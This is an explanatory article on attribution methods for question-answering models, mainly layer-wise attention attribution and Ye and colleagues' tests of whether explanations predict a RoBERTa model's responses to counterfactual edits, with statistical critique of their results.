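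The scores have other weaknesses. They can be positive or negative, so a pair that matters in two heads in opposite directions can have a total near zero. The scaling also leaves the text intact but puts the model in states that never occur in normal use. At α = 0.5, for example, the weights in each row add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Ye and colleagues mention a similar concern about ordinary integrated gradients, whose intermediate word vectors do not correspond to real words.

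A link's score measures what that one link contributes. The score is pairwise, but it isn't an interaction as defined earlier, because two words can have a strong link even if their effects on the answer are additive. If links from the question to the two countries replace the two facts in the comparing model and the shortcut model, joint scaling gives each link 0.5 in both models, just as integrated gradients did for the facts.

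### One layer at a time

Ye and colleagues object to scaling the attention weights in every layer together. In a transformer, the weights in the upper layers depend on what the lower layers have computed, but joint scaling treats all the weights as independent inputs. They say this may distort the gradients for links in the lower layers and make the scores for those links inaccurate.

As an extreme example, suppose a link in the first layer affects the answer only by determining a weight in the second layer. Let the first link's weight be 0.5, let the model compute the second weight as 1.6 times the first, which gives 0.8, and let the output equal the second weight. Joint scaling sets the second weight directly instead of computing it from the first, so changing the first weight has no effect on the output and the first link's score is 0. Yet if the first link were cut and the model recomputed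 the second weight, the output would fall from 0.8 to 0.

The layer-wise version scales the attention in one layer and lets the model compute the attention in the other layers as usual. For layer k, the formula becomes

Attr(Aₖ) = Aₖ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F₍ₖ₎(αAₖ) / ∂Aₖ dα,

where F₍ₖ₎ is the output when only layer k's weights are set by hand. In the illustration, the first link now scores 0.8. The final pairwise score is again a sum over heads and layers.

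With this correction, the scores may no longer add up to the output. Suppose the output is a₁ × a₂, with one link in each of two layers, a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.8, and this time neither weight depends on the other. The output is 0.4. Under joint scaling, the gradient for the first link is 0.8α, which averages 0.4, and multiplying by 0.5 gives a score of 0.2. The second link also gets 0.2, so the scores add up to the output. Under layer-wise scaling, the second link stays at full strength while the first grows, so the gradient for the first is 0.8 throughout and its score is 0.4. The second link also gets 0.4, so the scores add up to 0.8, twice the output.

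| | Link in layer 1 | Link in layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers scaled together | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One layer scaled at a time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The layer-wise total is twice the output because each link in a chain gets credit for the whole chain. If the output were a product of 12 links in 12 layers, the total would be 12 times the output. A layer-wise score is therefore not a share of the output, although the scores within a single layer do add up to the drop in output when that layer's attention is switched off. The scores can still be useful for ranking pairs or comparing examples, but longer chains will tend to get higher totals.

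Layer-wise scaling can also separate the comparing model from the shortcut model if the links to the two countries are in different layers. Each link then gets the same score as a fact removed on its own, 1 in the comparing model and 0 in the shortcut model, so these scores share the known defect of leave-one-out scores. If the two links are in the same layer, scaling increases them together and each scores 0.5 in both models. So two models that behave identically can receive different explanations just because one reads both facts in the same layer.

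Twenty steps for each of 12 layers takes 240 runs with gradients, or 1,600 for a model with 80 layers. That is still far fewer than ArchDetect needs for a long passage, but interaction-based methods can take a long time, according to the study's code page, *EvalQAExpl* by xiye17. The extra computation seems worthwhile on yes/no comparison questions, where the layer-wise scores predicted the model's behaviour much better than the joint scores.

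### Is a link between positions a pair of words?

In the first layer, a high score for positions 4 and 87 describes a link between the words at those positions. In later layers, each position contains information from many others, so the score links two mixtures. Brunner and colleagues raise this objection to reading attention as a relation between words. They object specifically to methods that sum the attention to one position over several layers, since the position may hold a different mixture in each. Both versions of attention attribution sum over layers in this way.

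To measure the mixing, Brunner and colleagues took the gradient of each position's vector at each layer with respect to every input word. A word's share is the size of its gradient divided by the total for all words. They used the base version of BERT and 408 inputs from a paraphrase dataset, averaging 58 tokens each.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own word | Positions where the own word has the largest share |
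|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 100% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 82% |
| 12 | 10.7% | about 70% |

This could easily mislead someone reading an explanation of the Iron Maiden question. By an upper layer, the position of "Maiden" may hold the information that the band is from the UK. If the model then gets the country from that position, most of the score goes to the pair "same" and "Maiden", and little goes to "UK". That reader would conclude that the model matched the band's name and ignored its country, and would wrongly predict that changing "UK" to "Australia" makes no difference.

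The objection has some replies, partly from the same paper. A share of 10.7% is still about six times what each word would have if all 58 contributed equally. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input words, and it picked out the correct word for 93% of positions. The map only had to choose among the words in the same input, which is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary, but the result still shows that most positions remain tied to their own words.

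Being able to recover a word from its position is not quite enough, because the link can pass on something else that the position has absorbed. Brunner and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether recovering the word justifies treating the vector as that word.

They also found that the mixing is mostly local. A position's nearest neighbours contribute the most at every depth, although distant words contribute more in later layers than in earlier ones. A link in an upper layer is therefore often closer to a link between two phrases than between two words. Adding up the scores of all links that touch a phrase should be safer than interpreting only the strongest pair.

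Keeping the layers separate would also help. Hao and colleagues did this in one analysis, joining the strongest links in each layer into a tree. The layer-wise version suits such a display well because its scores are complete within each layer.

The percentages may not hold for reading-comprehension models. Brunner and colleagues studied BERT before any training on question answering, and their inputs were much shorter than a question with a passage. Their measure also relies on gradients at a single point, which can miss an influence that has levelled off. But the basic objection applies to any transformer with more than one layer. It is a stronger objection to reading a score as "the model connected these two words" than to using the scores to predict behaviour, because we can check a prediction without knowing what each position contains.

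### Newer gradient methods for language models

Most current language models are decoder-only, which means each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. BERT and RoBERTa have links in both directions. If a prompt for a decoder-only model puts the question after the context, question words can receive information from context words, but not the reverse. The direction of a link between a question word and a context word therefore depends on which comes first in the prompt.

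Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed a method for such models that uses second derivatives. These derivatives form the Hessian, a matrix that records how the effect of one input coordinate changes as another coordinate changes. It sounds like a natural way to score pairs of tokens, but HETA returns a single non-negative score for each token i:

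Attr(i) = M(i) × [β S(i) + γ I(i)].

M(i) is the token's share of the attention flow that ends at the answer, S(i) is its curvature score from the Hessian, and I(i) measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. Pramanik and colleagues set both β and γ to 0.5.

The Hessian has a block for every pair of tokens, and the block for two different tokens contains their interaction. HETA's working formula for S(i) uses only the block that pairs a token with itself. An appendix instead defines S(i) as the sum of absolute values across all the token's blocks, which includes interactions but merges them into one unsigned number.

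Neither definition distinguishes the comparing model from the shortcut model. If their outputs are written as x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, each fact's second derivative with itself is zero in both models. The mixed derivative is +1 in the comparing model and −1 in the shortcut model, so its absolute value is the same in both. HETA's masking term can distinguish them, but only because it removes one fact at a time. Pramanik and colleagues also show that the scores approximately add up to the total change in the output's log-probability if the blocks for different tokens are negligible. This means assuming that tokens hardly interact, which is a poor assumption for a question that compares two facts.

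This design is partly due to the amount of computation required. For a 512-token input to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, the Hessian has more than 4 trillion entries. Even with one score per token, Pramanik and colleagues use a compressed approximation in overlapping windows of 512 tokens. For Llama-3.1 70B, they compute second derivatives only in the last six layers. They acknowledge that HETA takes more time and memory than other methods and becomes less efficient on long texts.

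HETA beat nine other attribution methods in every reported comparison. With GPT-J, on a test of whether a model keeps track of related words across distracting sentences, it scored 10.3 on one measure of faithfulness, and the next best method scored 2.05. That measure is based on how the output shifts when tokens are perturbed. HETA's own masking term computes something similar, so part of its advantage may come from that similarity.

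A second test is closer to reading comprehension. Pramanik and colleagues joined a passage from a story to a passage that answers a science question, then subtracted the story's share of attribution from the science passage's share. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, higher than every other method tested. However, a difference between two shares of the same total cannot exceed 1, so the reported scores must use a different scale from the one stated. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because attribution could fall on the right passage whether the model compares two facts or takes a shortcut.

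Other recent methods also condense information about links into per-token scores. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, compute integrated gradients at every layer and combine them with the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. This gives each token a signed score. They tested the method on classification tasks such as sentiment and hate speech detection. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which uses only the links from the position that generates the next token to each earlier token. These links form one row of each attention matrix and do not include the links between the question and the text.

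The directional scores of Baniecki and colleagues are the exception, because they turn any per-token attribution method, including those based on gradients or attention, into a pairwise one. Each score measures how one token changes another's attribution, averaged over random orders of adding the other tokens.

Baniecki and colleagues tried this with AttnLRP, a method that traces an output back through the attention layers, on a small transformer that adds integers. When a minus sign preceded a number, AttnLRP gave one a positive score and the other a negative score, which is hard to interpret. The directional scores showed that the minus sign raised the number's attribution by 5.38, while the number lowered the minus sign's attribution by 1.95.

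The procedure has to compute attributions on inputs with many tokens masked, so it brings back the unnatural inputs that attention attribution avoided. The newer methods therefore do little to settle whether scores for links predict a model's answers better than scores for single words. Ye and colleagues tested this directly, starting with yes/no comparison questions.

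## A test on yes/no comparison questions

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), first released as *Evaluating Explanations for Reading Comprehension with Realistic Counterfactuals*, judged an explanation by whether it helps predict how a model responds to edits to the text. On 50 yes/no comparison questions from HotpotQA, their own method, layer-wise attention attribution, predicted the model's behaviour best. Ye and colleagues concluded that pairwise scores suit reading comprehension better than per-token scores. The yes/no results are good evidence that the layer-wise scores contain information about the model, but much weaker evidence for pairwise scores in general.

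### From an explanation to a prediction

The protocol starts from a hypothesis about the model, here that it compares the two properties the question asks about. Ye and colleagues then write realistic counterfactuals, changed versions of an example that still read as a normal question and text. They run the model on each version and label the example z = 1 if any answer differs from the original one, and z = 0 otherwise. Finally, they predict z using only the explanation of the original example.

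An explanation can contain thousands of scores, so they reduce it to one number, f, the total score of the words that name the properties. For per-token methods,

f = Σ sᵢ, summed over every property token i.

For pairwise methods,

f = Σ sᵢⱼ, summed over every pair in which i or j is a property token.

Ye and colleagues predict that the answer will change if f is above a threshold. Simulation accuracy is the share of correct predictions at the best threshold. They also report the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that f is higher for a randomly chosen example whose answer changed than for a randomly chosen one whose answer didn't, so chance level is 50%.

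In an earlier experiment of this kind, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict a model's decisions with the help of an explanation. A threshold is a much cruder predictor than a person, but its predictions don't draw on knowledge of films or nationalities, which people could use to reason about the question and make up for a poor explanation.

One question in the study asks whether two films are both documentaries. The text describes each as a documentary, and the model correctly answers "yes". Integrated gradients and DiffMask both give high scores to the two occurrences of "documentary", so a user would think that the model had checked both films. Ye and colleagues then made three versions of the text, replacing the first "documentary", the second, or both with "romance". The correct answer for all three is "no", but the model still answered "yes".

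The layer-wise scores looked less convincing, but they led to the right prediction, that changing "documentary" would make no difference. Most of the credit went to links with the question, and the links involving "documentary" scored low.

The integrated gradients scores may still have been accurate, because the method compares "documentary" with a blank, whereas the test compares it with "romance". If a model answers "yes" only when each paragraph contains some genre word, both words would get high scores even though the choice of genre doesn't affect the answer. The heat map misleads because readers assume that replacing a highlighted word with a different one would have changed the answer.

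### Fifty questions, four versions each

Most yes/no questions in HotpotQA follow one of two templates, "Are A and B both …?" or "Are A and B of the same …?". Ye and colleagues marked the words in the text that name the two properties. If these differed, as with a French and a German astronaut, they used the two words as substitutes for each other. If they were the same, they chose a similar word as the substitute. Each question then has four versions including the original, which makes 200 in total. These are the four for a question about whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality:

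| Derrickson in the text | Wood in the text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| American (original) | American (original) | yes |
| English | American | no |
| American | English | no |
| English | English | yes |

They looked through 61 questions to get 50, skipping 11 that compare something the text never names outright, such as whether Yangzhou and Jiangyan District are both considered coastal cities. The results therefore apply to questions where someone can point to the words that matter, which is the easier case for any attribution method.

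The model was a RoBERTa with an F1 score of 77.2 on HotpotQA's development set, where F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. According to the code page by xiye17, another RoBERTa model ranks the ten paragraphs and passes only two to this model.

The model's answer changed between versions for 26 of the 50 questions. For the other 24, it gave the same answer to all four versions even though the correct answer changed, so it got at least one version of each question wrong. That is a poor result for a model whose overall score was comparable to those of other strong RoBERTa systems at the time.

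But a label of z = 1 doesn't prove that the model compares anything. A model that answers "no" whenever the text contains "English" gets three of the four versions in the table right, and its label is 1. A model that uses only Derrickson's nationality also gets a label of 1. The label measures whether the answer is sensitive to the property words, which is necessary for comparing them but not sufficient.

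The model had other weaknesses that property words cannot explain. On HotpotQA questions, Ye and colleagues found that reordering the paragraphs often changed the prediction. They suspect a bias towards certain positions, such as the first paragraph, and note that current attribution methods cannot reveal it.

### One pairwise method did well

The number of correct predictions follows from the reported accuracies:

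| Basis of the prediction | What it scores | Correct out of 50 | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise attention attribution | Pairs | 42 | 84.0% |
| LIME | Tokens | 36 | 72.0% |
| SHAP | Tokens | 36 | 72.0% |
| Integrated gradients | Tokens | 36 | 72.0% |
| DiffMask | Tokens | 33 | 66.0% |
| Attention attribution, all layers at once | Pairs | 33 | 66.0% |
| Model's confidence in its original answer | – | 32 | 64.0% |
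| Archipelago | Groups | 28 | 56.0% |
| Always predicting a change | – | 26 | 52.0% |

The layer-wise method also had the highest AUC, 87.9, compared with 75.2 for integrated gradients, 63.6 for plain attention attribution, 60.2 for DiffMask and 53.2 for Archipelago. (One sentence in the first version of the study puts the layer-wise method's success rate at 88%, which seems to be the AUC and not the accuracy.)

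Ye and colleagues offer explanations for two of the weak results. DiffMask gives many tokens high scores, so it is hard to tell which matter more, and Archipelago relies on nearly blank inputs.

Only one of the three methods that score pairs or groups beat the per-token methods. The three averaged 68.7% accuracy, slightly below the 70.5% average of the four per-token methods. Plain and layer-wise attention attribution score the same links, and Ye and colleagues reduced each method's scores to a single number in the same way. Yet their accuracies differ by 18 points, more than the 12 points between the layer-wise method and the best per-token methods. How a method computes its scores evidently matters at least as much as whether it scores pairs.

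The first version of the study also tried the methods on artificial yes/no questions, which ask whether two entities have the same relation. Ye and colleagues built this data so that no shortcut could work. Since their model answered new examples perfectly, it had to be using the six tokens that determine the answer. They took the six tokens that each explanation scored highest and measured the overlap with those six, again as an F1 score:

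| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.69 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 0.67 |
| DiffMask | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 |
| Attention attribution, all layers at once | 0.55 |
| Random choice | 0.45 |

Archipelago went from last place to first, possibly because the artificial texts contain only a few tokens, so blanking out the rest is less drastic. Finding the relevant words may also be a different task from predicting what happens when they change. Ye and colleagues call this a test of plausibility, although the overlap is more informative than usual here because the model has no other way to get the answers right. The results slightly favour the interaction methods, but their lead over DiffMask is small, and plain attention attribution did no better than integrated gradients.

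### Is 42 out of 50 better than 36?

The study contains 200 texts, but the methods make only one prediction for each set of four, so the sample size is 50. The layer-wise method got 42 correct, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 71% to 92%. For the per-token methods with 36 correct, the interval runs from 58% to 83%.

All the methods were tested on the same questions, so a fairer check is to count the questions on which two methods disagree. Suppose the layer-wise method got right everything that integrated gradients got right, plus six more. The exact version of McNemar's test, the usual test for such paired results, then gives p = 0.03. If it gained eight questions and lost two, the lead is still six, but p rises to 0.11. If the two methods disagreed on as many questions as their totals allow, p would be 0.29. We can't tell from the accuracies alone which of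 these happened. Ye and colleagues report a significance test, which they describe in the caption of their results table as a test of accuracy, but they put the significance markers beside the AUC figures.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that experiments in language processing are often too small. It warns that small samples can rarely give reliable evidence of an improvement, and that gains that reach significance are likely to exaggerate the true effect or even get its direction wrong. The yes/no test would need roughly 110 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points, if the two methods disagreed on a fifth of the questions.

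The choice of threshold adds to the problem, since Ye and colleagues picked the best threshold for each method on the same 50 questions they used to measure its accuracy. They say they didn't have enough data to train a proper predictor. Choosing a threshold this way can make a method look better than it is. In medical screening, *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found that it overstated the share of depressed patients detected, by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 2.2 points in samples of 500.

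A score with no predictive value would rank the 50 yes/no questions, 26 that changed and 24 that didn't, in random order. Cutting that list at whichever place gives the most correct predictions gets about 29 right (58%) on average, and 32 or more roughly one time in seven. The baseline for this test is therefore closer to 58% than to the 52% from always predicting a change.

The confidence scores have an AUC of 49.8, so they ranked the questions no better than chance, yet they reached 64% accuracy with the best threshold. Archipelago's 56% is below what a random score would get on average. However, a random score would get 36 or more questions right less than 1% of the time, so LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients very probably carry information about the model, and the layer-wise scores almost certainly do.

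Ye and colleagues' AUC results are a good answer to the threshold objection, because the layer-wise method leads integrated gradients by a similar margin, 12.7 points. But the AUC is computed from the same small sample, and its standard error is about 5 points for the layer-wise method and 7 for integrated gradients. The layer-wise method is probably better than the per-token methods on this model and these questions, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

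### The pairs disappear before the prediction

A pairwise score is useful mainly because it shows which question word the model related to which word in the text, but the test never uses this information. Suppose the only link involving "American" that scores above zero is one to "nationality" in the question, with a score of 0.8. If that link went to a comma instead, with the same score, the explanation would no longer describe a sensible comparison, but f would still be 0.8 and the prediction would be the same.

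If the property is a single token, f is a per-token score, the total of all links that touch that token. If the property has several tokens, f is the sum of their per-token scores, except that a link between two of them counts once instead of twice. So one could add up the layer-wise scores into one number per token, show them as an ordinary heat map, and get almost the same predictions. The experiment shows that attribution through attention can work well, provided one scales a single layer at a time, but not that scoring pairs of tokens helped.

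To test whether the pairs help, one could keep the method fixed and change only the inputs to f. One version could use the total for each property word, and another could use only the links between the property words and the part of the question that names the property ("same nationality"). If the second version predicted better, the improvement would have to come from knowing which words go together.

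The layer-wise method may also have an advantage unrelated to pairs. Its scores can resemble leave-one-out scores, and the test is very similar to leave-one-out because it checks whether replacing a fact changes the answer. The seven methods don't include the obvious per-token comparison, which would be to mask each property word by itself and record how far the model's confidence falls.

In the study's defence, it applies the same simple rule to every method, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that better rules, or predictors trained on many more counterfactuals, might make better use of some of them. A richer rule could well favour pairwise scores, because they contain more information.

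### Running the model again

Changing the text and running the model is a much easier way to find out whether the model's answer changes. Three runs give the label with certainty, whereas the layer-wise scores take 240 runs with gradients on a 12-layer model and are wrong about 8 questions in 50.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make this argument in general form in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider attribution methods that are complete (the scores add up to the total change in output) and linear (here, when features don't interact, each gets the score it would get if it were the only one). SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. They prove that for any reasonably flexible class of models, such as neural networks, someone who sees only these scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at how the output responds to a change in a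 feature. Infinitely many pairs of models have identical scores but behave differently near the input. The comparing model and the shortcut model are a small example of such a pair, since each fact scores 0.5 in both.

Yet SHAP and integrated gradients got 72% in the yes/no test, clearly better than guessing. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst case. The theorem requires a rule to work for every model in the class, while Ye and colleagues tested one trained RoBERTa, and training may rarely produce the worst cases. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in practice, on eight standard datasets of tables and images.

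They see two problems. Making the scores add up to a total has little to do with predicting the effect of a change, and a baseline brings in the model's behaviour on inputs far from the one of interest. The first problem doesn't apply to the layer-wise method, whose scores don't add up to the output. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this method, but that doesn't guarantee that it works.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. Ye and colleagues want explanations that allow conclusions about new inputs without running the model on them. Such explanations would be most valuable when nobody knows in advance which words to change. In the yes/no test, however, a person marks the property words before the method computes f, and finding substitutes for them then takes little extra work. Counterfactuals are a sensible way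 to check explanations, but this test doesn't show that explanations can replace them.

### Larger models and newer ones

In a related study, *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) examined five BERT-family models of various sizes. They spelled out the steps a careful reader would take to answer a question, then used saliency scores (a kind of per-token score) and counterfactuals to see whether the models relied on the right information. Models with larger encoders were more likely to do so on comparison questions, but not on questions that depend on working out who or what a word refers to.

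Even the larger models had trouble generalising. Ray Choudhury and colleagues think the models had learned specific word patterns rather than the general principle of comparison, which fits the fact that RoBERTa's answer never changed for 24 of 50 questions. A high score on the right word therefore isn't enough to show that a model can compare nationalities, since it can rely on "American" in a familiar type of sentence without having that ability. The study didn't compare per-token scores with pairwise ones.

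No replication of the yes/no experiment on newer models appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest study is Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that adds unanswerable questions. They swapped each question for another about the same passage, which gave 1,204 pairs. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to the new question, once with and once without an explanation of that model's answer to the old one. Hong and Roth computed attributions with MExGen, a perturbation method based on SHAP, and turned them into short sentences such as "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are …".

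| Explanation added | Change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Individual tokens barely helped, even when two or three were named. This agrees with the general complaint about per-token scores, but the improvement here came from using whole sentences. Hong and Roth did not test pairwise scores, and they left out methods based on gradients or attention, partly because these lack standard implementations for generative models. The gains from sentences also don't seem very robust. When Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate the tested models' answers, with and without their explanations, only the step-by-step reasoning consistently helped it, and the gains from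 attributions did not carry over.

Their results also show a weakness of using a language model as the predictor. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the question rather than about Llama. The single threshold in the yes/no test is cruder but much less prone to this problem.

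Most other recent work applies the prediction test to models' explanations of their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, with both people and language models as predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that such explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for every model tested. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no gain from the explanations of two Qwen models with any of five predictors. After extra training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The paper suggests that a different mix of tasks may explain the disagreement. If so, a result from 50 questions of two types, on one model, may not hold in other settings.

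Repeating the yes/no experiment would not be hard, because the page by xiye17 has the 50 annotated questions and the evaluation script, and the changed texts work with any model. With a better model, though, it might be too easy to predict whether the answer changes. If the answer changed for 48 of the 50 questions, always predicting a change would be right 96% of the time, and no explanation could do much better. A useful replication would need harder comparisons, on which a current model's answer stays the same about as often as RoBERTa's did.

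## Tests on two-step questions and on misleading sentences

One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a junior ice hockey team, played their home games. A careful reader first finds the arena's name, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and then its capacity. But if the text gives the capacity of only one arena, a model can ignore the hockey team, look for any number of seats and still answer correctly. Models often take this shortcut on bridge questions, answering the main part and skipping the clause that identifies the entity.

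Ye and colleagues used the protocol of the yes/no test to check whether explanations can reveal this shortcut before a misleading sentence causes an error. Layer-wise attention attribution again performed best, but its lead over the best per-token method shrank from 12 percentage points to about 2.

### Any government position will do

In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the main part of the question is "What government position is held by the woman", and the rest specifies which woman. The layer-wise explanation attributed the answer mostly to the main part. Its strongest link joined "what government position" to "United States Ambassador" in the text, which suggests that the model was matching any government position, regardless of who held it. Ye and colleagues then added a sentence saying that Hillary Clinton was US secretary of state from 2009 to 2013. The sentence is unrelated to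 the woman in the question, but the model's answer changed to "United States secretary". They consider this a realistic counterfactual because a search system could easily have retrieved a document containing that sentence.

In another example, the explanation highlighted "American animated television" and "Teen Titans", both from the later part of the question, and the model kept its answer.

For the full test, they picked 50 bridge questions at random, and two of the researchers each wrote one misleading sentence per question. Each sentence answers the main part with the wrong entity and leaves the correct answer unchanged. For the hockey question, one sentence gives the capacity of an arena in Munich and the other that of the Tacoma Dome. The model's answer changed for 28 of the 50 questions (56%). To predict these changes, Ye and colleagues used

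f = importance of the main part / importance of the whole question,

where importance is again a sum of scores. A high f means that the model relies mostly on the main part, so they predict that its answer will change.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct out of 50 | Simulation accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 39 | 78.0% | 81.7 |
| SHAP | 38 | 76.0% | 75.0 |
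| LIME | 37 | 74.0% | 71.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 36 | 72.0% | 77.9 |
| Attention attribution, all layers at once | 36 | 72.0% | 79.1 |
| DiffMask | 34 | 68.0% | 62.3 |
| Model's confidence in its original answer | 33 | 66.0% | 65.9 |
| Archipelago | 31 | 62.0% | 57.5 |
| Always predicting a change | 28 | 56.0% | – |

The layer-wise method gets only one more question right than SHAP. Its AUC is 2.6 points higher than that of plain attention attribution and 3.8 points higher than that of integrated gradients, but the standard error of its own AUC is about 6 points. The scores do have predictive value, though. With the best threshold, a score with none would get about 30 questions right on average, and 36 or more only about 1% of the time. Archipelago gets 31 right, which is hardly better than that average.

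The study's significance markers seem to refer to AUC, not accuracy. In the bridge results, LIME got 37 correct and is marked as significantly worse than the layer-wise method, but integrated gradients got only 36 and has no marker. By AUC, the layer-wise method was significantly better than LIME, DiffMask, Archipelago and the model's confidence, but not significantly better than SHAP, integrated gradients or plain attention attribution.

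The labels are also rather noisy. A model that ignores the identifying clause may still keep its answer if neither added sentence is convincing, and the study would then count it as reasoning correctly. At least one printed example asks about an award won by the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel, but the text names Manuel Neuer as his father instead of Peter Schmeichel. If the experiment used that text, a model that followed both steps would have found no answer.

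Another weakness is that f is a ratio of sums that can include negative scores, so it can't always be read as a share. For example, if the main part scores 0.6 and the clause −0.5, then f = 0.6 / 0.1 = 6.

### Adversarial SQuAD

For questions about a single paragraph, Ye and colleagues used Jia and Liang's attack, which adds a misleading sentence to the passage. Their RoBERTa model scored 92.2 F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions and 68.0 on the adversarial ones. Jia and Liang had created five attacks per question, and crowdworkers had paraphrased and filtered them. Ye and colleagues kept only questions with more than three valid attacks, which left 276 base questions and 1,506 texts in total. The task was to predict whether the model would resist every attack on a question.

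Here f is the total importance of the question's keywords, which are its proper nouns and numbers. In "What Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50", the keywords are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". A model that uses all of them should not be misled by an added sentence about a different event, so a high f predicts that the answer will stay the same. In one example, the layer-wise explanation assigned importance to "what typeface" but not to "ABC", the entity in the question, and an added sentence did change the answer.

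Unlike Mudrakarta and colleagues' rule for the same attack, this one never looks at the added sentence.

| Basis of the prediction | Simulation accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 70.0% | 72.1 |
| Attention attribution, all layers at once | 69.4% | 72.5 |
| LIME | 67.7% | 68.3 |
| SHAP | 65.9% | 68.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.6% | 61.1 |
| Archipelago | 58.6% | 56.2 |
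| Model's confidence in its original answer | 58.3% | 57.8 |
| DiffMask | 57.6% | 53.6 |
| Always predicting the more common outcome | 52.1% | – |

The layer-wise method was significantly better than every other method except plain attention attribution. Its lead over LIME is only about six questions in 276, but the sample is more than five times as large as in the other two tests, so this is the most reliable of the three comparisons. It is also the only one in which both attention methods beat all four per-token methods on accuracy. This is some evidence for attributing through attention, but not for scoring pairs or groups in general, since Archipelago was again near the bottom. Scaling one layer at a time made almost no difference here, although it raised accuracy by 18 points on the yes/no questions.

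An accuracy of 70% is also not very high. Part of the problem may be the choice of keywords, which leaves out ordinary words such as "stadium" and "considered". A model could give little weight to the keywords that a question shares with other questions and still tell two events apart by the verb.

### Why the advantage shrank

| Test | Lead over the best per-token method, accuracy | Lead over the best per-token method, AUC |
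|---|---|---|
| Yes/no comparison questions | 12.0 points | 12.7 points |
| Bridge questions | 2.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 2.3 points | 3.8 points |

Ye and colleagues note that per-token scores did somewhat better on bridge questions, but they don't explain why. With only 50 yes/no questions, chance could easily have exaggerated the lead. There is also good reason to expect less from interactions on bridge questions, because per-token scores can already reveal that a model ignores part of the question.

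Let v be a model's confidence in its answer, scaled from 0 to 1, and suppose we can mask only the two parts of the question. One model needs both parts, and another uses only the main part.

| | Needs both parts | Uses the main part only |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(main part only) | 0 | 1 |
| v(clause only) | 0 | 0 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the main part | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the clause | 0.5 | 0 |
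| f | 0.5 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | 0 |

The interaction distinguishes the two models, but so do the Shapley values, because a part that never affects the output gets a value of zero. In the Iron Maiden example, both models used both facts and differed only in how they combined them, so their Shapley values were identical. The shortcut on bridge questions is a simpler failure that one number per token is enough to detect.

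The score f also makes poor use of the pairwise methods. It counts every link with at least one end in the main part. A strong link between "arena" and "Lewiston Maineiacs" inside the question therefore raises f and predicts that the model is easy to mislead, even though the link suggests that the model combined the two parts. The score leaves out any link between the two mentions of the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, one in each paragraph, because neither end is in the question. That link is probably the best sign that a model carried the arena's name from one step to the next, so a test designed for pairwise scores would have started with it.

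Every method is also limited in the two tests that add a misleading sentence, because the original text has no scores for that sentence. In the yes/no test, the words that changed were already in the original text and had scores. A model might ignore the hockey team when the text mentions one arena, since it can answer without it, but pay attention to the team when there are two. On the original text, this model could behave exactly like one that always ignores the team, and its explanation would look the same. The explanation would correctly describe the shortcut the model takes there, but it would not show that the model stops taking it when a second arena is added.

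### When the paragraphs change places

When Ye and colleagues reordered the paragraphs, no attribution method showed why the model's answers changed. They reported no figures for this apparent position bias.

The format of the explanations makes this failure hard to avoid. The words are the same in every order, and the methods score only words or the links between them. Masking a word doesn't change its position, so position never gets its own score. A heat map might show that the model made little use of a paragraph, but not that the model would have used it if it had come first.

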